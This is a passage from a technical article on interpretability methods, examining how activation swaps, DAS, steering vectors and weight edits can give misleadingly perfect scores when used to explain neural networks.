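The researchers compared the register edit with function vectors, a form of steering that averages the outputs of selected attention heads over examples of a task. On new Q8 sequences, steering produced the desired next state 64% of the time, not far below the register edit's rate. But the change it made inside the model was 2.19 times as large as the register edit's, and at most 13.4% of that change's squared length lay in the register's subspace. Steering therefore did not write directly to the register the researchers had found, though later layers might still have converted the change into such a write.

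They then tested two ordinary word tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model and translating English to Spanish in a Llama model. The source prompt gave ten correct examples before the question. The base prompt contained the same words but paired them wrongly, such as "dog" with the Spanish word for "cat". If steering recreated the state that correct examples produce, inserting that state from the source prompt should work too. The steering vector should also work when scaled to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts.

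Each edit acted at the last token of the prompt. The score is how much the edit raised the right answer's log-probability relative to the alternative's, divided by the increase from inserting the source's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Edit | Qwen, present to past | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Source activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
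| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The usual steering vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. These vectors steered the models, but swapping in the model's own activation at the same site had almost no effect. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the vector recreates a state the model normally uses there. Writing the vector into a bias would make the edit permanent, but wouldn't make the edited state more natural.

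The effect depended on more than the steering vector's length. In Llama, four other vectors of the same length scored between −0.316 and 0.085, so direction mattered. In Qwen, three other vectors derived from task activations scored between 0.612 and 0.665, higher than the intended vector, while a random vector scored 0.175. When Shih and colleagues subtracted the steering vector a few layers after adding it, the task-specific effect disappeared in both models. They found no sign that either model had quickly turned the vector into a lasting state of its own.

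The failed single-layer patches show only that replacing one early activation wasn't enough to change the model's answer. Later layers could still read the wrong examples from earlier tokens, and information about the task might have been spread over several tokens or formed only later. Shih and colleagues chose each layer because steering worked well there, and tested only one task and one layer per model, so a swap at another site might have succeeded. The reference edit also replaces the last token's vector after the final layer, from which the model computes its answer, so it reproduces the source's answer by construction. It provides a scale for comparison but doesn't show where the model represents the task.

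## When can a successful swap still mislead?

In the three-neuron network, swaps along a misleading direction gave the predicted answer for every pair of inputs. A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) therefore doesn't guarantee that a network implements the high-level model. Successful swaps can also mislead in other ways, and static weight edits avoid only some of them.

### An alignment that does the computing

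DAS looks for a rotation, but causal abstraction allows any reversible map φ.

One network finds the larger of two positive numbers by adding three hidden values, ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 + x2), and halving the total. Swapping whole neurons was enough to reject the hypothesis that it checks which number is larger and then returns that number.

Now let φ translate each activation into the result of the check and the two input numbers:

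| Activation | Larger number, according to φ | Inputs, according to φ | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 8), from the input (3, 5) | second | 3, 5 | 5 |
| (0, −2, 8), from no input | first | 3, 5 | 3 |
| (6, 0, 10), from the input (8, 2) | first | 8, 2 | 8 |
| (−6, 0, 10), from no input | second | 8, 2 | 2 |

Swapping the check from (8, 2) into the run on (3, 5) means replacing "second" with "first" and translating back. The activation becomes (0, −2, 8) and the network returns 3, as predicted. The same procedure works for every pair of inputs in which the two numbers differ, so the rejected algorithm now has an IIA of 100%. But φ itself makes the comparison, and it gets the right output by using negative values that a ReLU never produces.

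Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a map nearly always exists. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some φ gives perfect agreement on all swaps if:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
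- the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. Their proof works through the layers in order, much like the example above. At each layer, φ gives every variable its own coordinate and keeps the rest of the information about the input in a spare coordinate. φ then matches each combination that a swap can create with an activation that leads to the predicted output.

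The theorem proves only that φ exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find it. They used a reversible neural network of up to ten layers as φ and trained it on the same kind of loss as DAS. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, IIA with a linear map fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer showed where the network being studied held the two equality checks. With the most complex maps, IIA was more than 80% even when that network had random weights.

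A second experiment used the task with sentences about Mary and John, on language models from the Pythia series with 31 to 410 million parameters. The high-level model checks whether the name order is ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA from the start of training. The linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely. The theorem does not cover the models that could not do the task, because it assumes that the network can solve it.

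An eight-layer φ is itself a trained network inserted into the forward pass, so unsurprisingly it can learn the task for the model. But IIA stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stores the first object's identity, probably because φ was too small. IIA on the Mary and John task was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in φ's training data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. But the trained maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set won't always expose the problem.

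The usual response is to restrict φ to linear maps, but this needs justification because some models may represent a variable non-linearly, and a linear search would miss it. Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction when there is reason to think that the features are linear. They lean towards linear representations because of their Pythia results, but admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Even with linear maps, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. Researchers who used probes never settled a similar argument about how complex a probe should be. For now, the choice of φ is an assumption that researchers have to defend with controls such as random weights and new names.

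A static weight edit has no φ, so this objection doesn't affect claims about how the edited model behaves. But the same weakness remains when the edit is used as evidence about the original model. Training can teach a random network a task, but that doesn't show the network was already doing the task before training.

### States that no input produces

Ordinary swaps can also create unnatural states, even though each inserted value comes from a real run. In the addition network, this doesn't happen if any triple can be an input. Inserting S = 9 into a run with x3 = 3 gives the same state as the input (4, 5, 3). But suppose the network only receives triples in which the third number is the sum of the first two, such as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 9). S and x3 are then always equal, so inserting S = 9 into a run with x3 = 3 creates a state that never occurred in training.

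*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that unnatural activations are hard to avoid when swapping individual neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. All swaps stay within the natural set only if it already contains every combination of the values each neuron naturally takes. A convex set meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes.

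They also measured the effect in real models using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one set of points must move to match another. They tested mean-difference steering and sparse autoencoder reconstructions in Llama 3 8B, and Boundless DAS in the price-range experiment with Alpaca. In all three cases, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than a second natural sample was.

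This distance alone doesn't show that an experiment is misleading. If the next weight matrix maps a change to zero, its output stays the same. Later layers may depend only on the sign of a coordinate, so inserting 2 or 5 has the same effect. But an experiment can mislead if the unnatural state activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show this. It assigns an input to class A if the sum of three ReLU units is above zero, and to class B otherwise. The edit adds the average difference between A and B activations to each B activation.

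| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the class from B to A, so the output alone can't be used to tell them apart. The first edit works entirely through unit 3, which is zero for every natural input, while the second works through unit 1, as a real A input can.

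When Grant and colleagues moved the edited activations to the nearest point between the two natural A activations, which is their midpoint, the class no longer changed. They take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the effect. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because no input produces the midpoint either, and the network doesn't assign it to class A.

Such an edit can also appear harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In a version of the network with a third class, C, and an additional context value, setting that value to 1 produces C from the first edited activation but never from a natural one. A researcher would have to test every context to rule this out completely, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting how far the edited activations are from natural ones.

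Their example adds a fixed vector, just as a bias change does, so static weight edits share this problem. It is often worse for weight edits, because the values they produce needn't come from any real input and the edit acts on every token. But the objection matters only for claims about the original network, because whatever an edited model computes on real inputs is natural for that model.

To keep swaps closer to natural states, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss. If a swap should produce S = 9 with x3 = 3, they look for real inputs with those values, such as (4, 5, 3) and (0, 9, 3), and average their activations. With h′ as the swapped activation and h* as this average, the loss becomes

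L = L(DAS) + ε · [½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h*)],

where ε sets the strength of the new term and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In the Alpaca experiment, small values of ε reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering IIA.

They also tested a version that applies only to the learned subspaces and replaces the DAS loss entirely. On simulated activations with two meaningful features and 16 noise dimensions, it reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA rose slightly from 0.997 to 0.9988. It also transferred better to classes not used to learn the alignment. Across 30 trained alignments, those with a greater distance in training tended to have lower accuracy on new classes (R² = 0.73).

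Reducing the distance doesn't guarantee that every normally silent unit stays silent, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. The method also needs real inputs with the right combination of values. In the network where S always equals x3, no input has S = 9 and x3 = 3, so there is nothing to average. Even in the Alpaca experiment, few existing prompts matched, so the researchers had to generate new ones.

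### Two algorithms with perfect scores

Suppose a site holds separate copies of x1, x2 and x3, and later layers add them. Replacing the first two copies from the base input b with those from the source input s gives s1 + s2 + b3. This matches the result of swapping the intermediate sum in an algorithm that adds the first two numbers first. Replacing the last two copies gives b1 + s2 + s3, which matches an algorithm that adds the last two first. Both algorithms have perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at this site, although the network hasn't added anything yet.

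Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. They took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler logic gates and tried every assignment of the gates to groups of neurons. They found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. This count excludes alignments that covered only part of another alignment's activation values.

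They then repeated the search with more algorithms, other logic gates and networks of different sizes. The median number of perfect alignments was 8 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of alignments, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

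These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Two alignments can place the same variable at different sites, and both can be right if one layer copies a value from another. Two different algorithms in the same network are harder to reconcile. The networks were tiny, and exhaustive searches aren't possible in large ones. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 sub-networks that could each do the work of the last layers. That result is about sub-networks rather than swaps, but it gives some reason to doubt that scale alone removes the problem.

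One possible reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if researchers can use it to predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions. They also find that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to narrow the candidates to one. For readers who want a single explanation, they suggest a stricter standard, under which an algorithm has to account for all of the network's states and leaving out any component requires a justification.

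Further swaps can also distinguish between some of the candidates. If a site holds only the sum of the first two numbers, no swap there can transfer x1 by itself. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran such tests in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using a GPT-2 small they had fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, DAS could swap each number separately, which suggests that the model hadn't yet combined them. By layer 11, DAS could swap only the complete sum. In the layers between, no algorithm with a meaningful intermediate step fitted perfectly, but the one that starts by adding the first two numbers fitted better than those that start with another pair.

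An average of 70% in such a layer is hard to interpret, because the algorithm might describe most inputs well or might be wrong about how the model works. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues dealt with partial success by searching for the largest set of inputs in which every swap between two members worked. Pîslar and colleagues later relaxed this rule and allowed different algorithms to describe different inputs. For example, the combined model might add the first two numbers first when x1 is small, and the last two first when x1 is larger.

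Their method tests swaps between all pairs of inputs and then builds groups that meet a chosen IIA. It assigns inputs that fit no group to a trivial model, which computes the answer without specifying any intermediate steps. The share of inputs outside the trivial model measures how informative the explanation is. This measure is needed because the trivial model had perfect IIA at every layer, so IIA alone would always favour it.

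They also applied the method to a logic task with 64 possible inputs. When they required an IIA of 100%, individual algorithms covered at most half of the inputs in layer 10, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80%, every individual algorithm covered all inputs, so combining them made no difference. A researcher who accepted 80% would have had no sign that different inputs needed different descriptions.

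However, combining algorithms makes a good fit easier to achieve. The method uses the same swaps to choose each group and to score it, and it ignores swaps between inputs in different groups. The researchers could list every input in these two tasks, but in ordinary language they would need to predict a new input's group before testing it.

A static weight edit is worse than an activation swap for choosing between algorithms, because a single edit usually rules out fewer of them. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to produce a certain behaviour, since the edit works regardless of which explanation is right.

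### Pairs that can't separate two hypotheses

Even algorithms that swaps at one site could easily separate may both get a perfect score if the researcher chooses the wrong pairs. Return to the original addition network, where S holds x1 + x2. One hypothesis correctly says that S holds this sum. Another says that it holds x2 + x3. For a swap at S, they predict

s1 + s2 + b3 and b1 + s2 + s3.

The two predictions are equal whenever s1 − s3 = b1 − b3. If the test uses only runs of three consecutive digits, such as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the first digit is always two less than the third, so both hypotheses make the same prediction for every pair of inputs.

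| Base | Source | Network's output | If S held x1 + x2 | If S held x2 + x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (7, 8, 9) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (7, 0, 1) | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The digits 0 to 9 contain eight such runs, which give 64 pairs of base and source. Both hypotheses have an IIA of 100% on these pairs. On all million pairs of three-digit inputs, the wrong hypothesis has an IIA of 6.7%. If nine-tenths of the test pairs came from consecutive runs and the rest were random, the wrong hypothesis would score about 91%, and readers could easily mistake it for a correct explanation with a few exceptions.

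Pîslar and colleagues point out that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to test. When there are too many inputs to test them all, researchers usually estimate IIA from a random sample, according to Méloux and colleagues. Random pairs would quickly rule out the wrong hypothesis here, but they are less useful when a task has only two possible answers and different algorithms often agree by chance. It is better to work out each hypothesis's predictions, then choose pairs for which they differ. In the table, the source (7, 0, 1) is enough to reject the wrong hypothesis. Choosing pairs this way can rule out only hypotheses that the researcher has thought of, so a random sample is still worth testing.

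A static weight edit doesn't use a source input, so testing it on every three-digit input takes 1,000 runs, instead of the million needed to test a swap on every pair of inputs. But testing every input doesn't help if the edit can't distinguish between the hypotheses, as with the bias change that had the same effect in the first-two and last-two networks.
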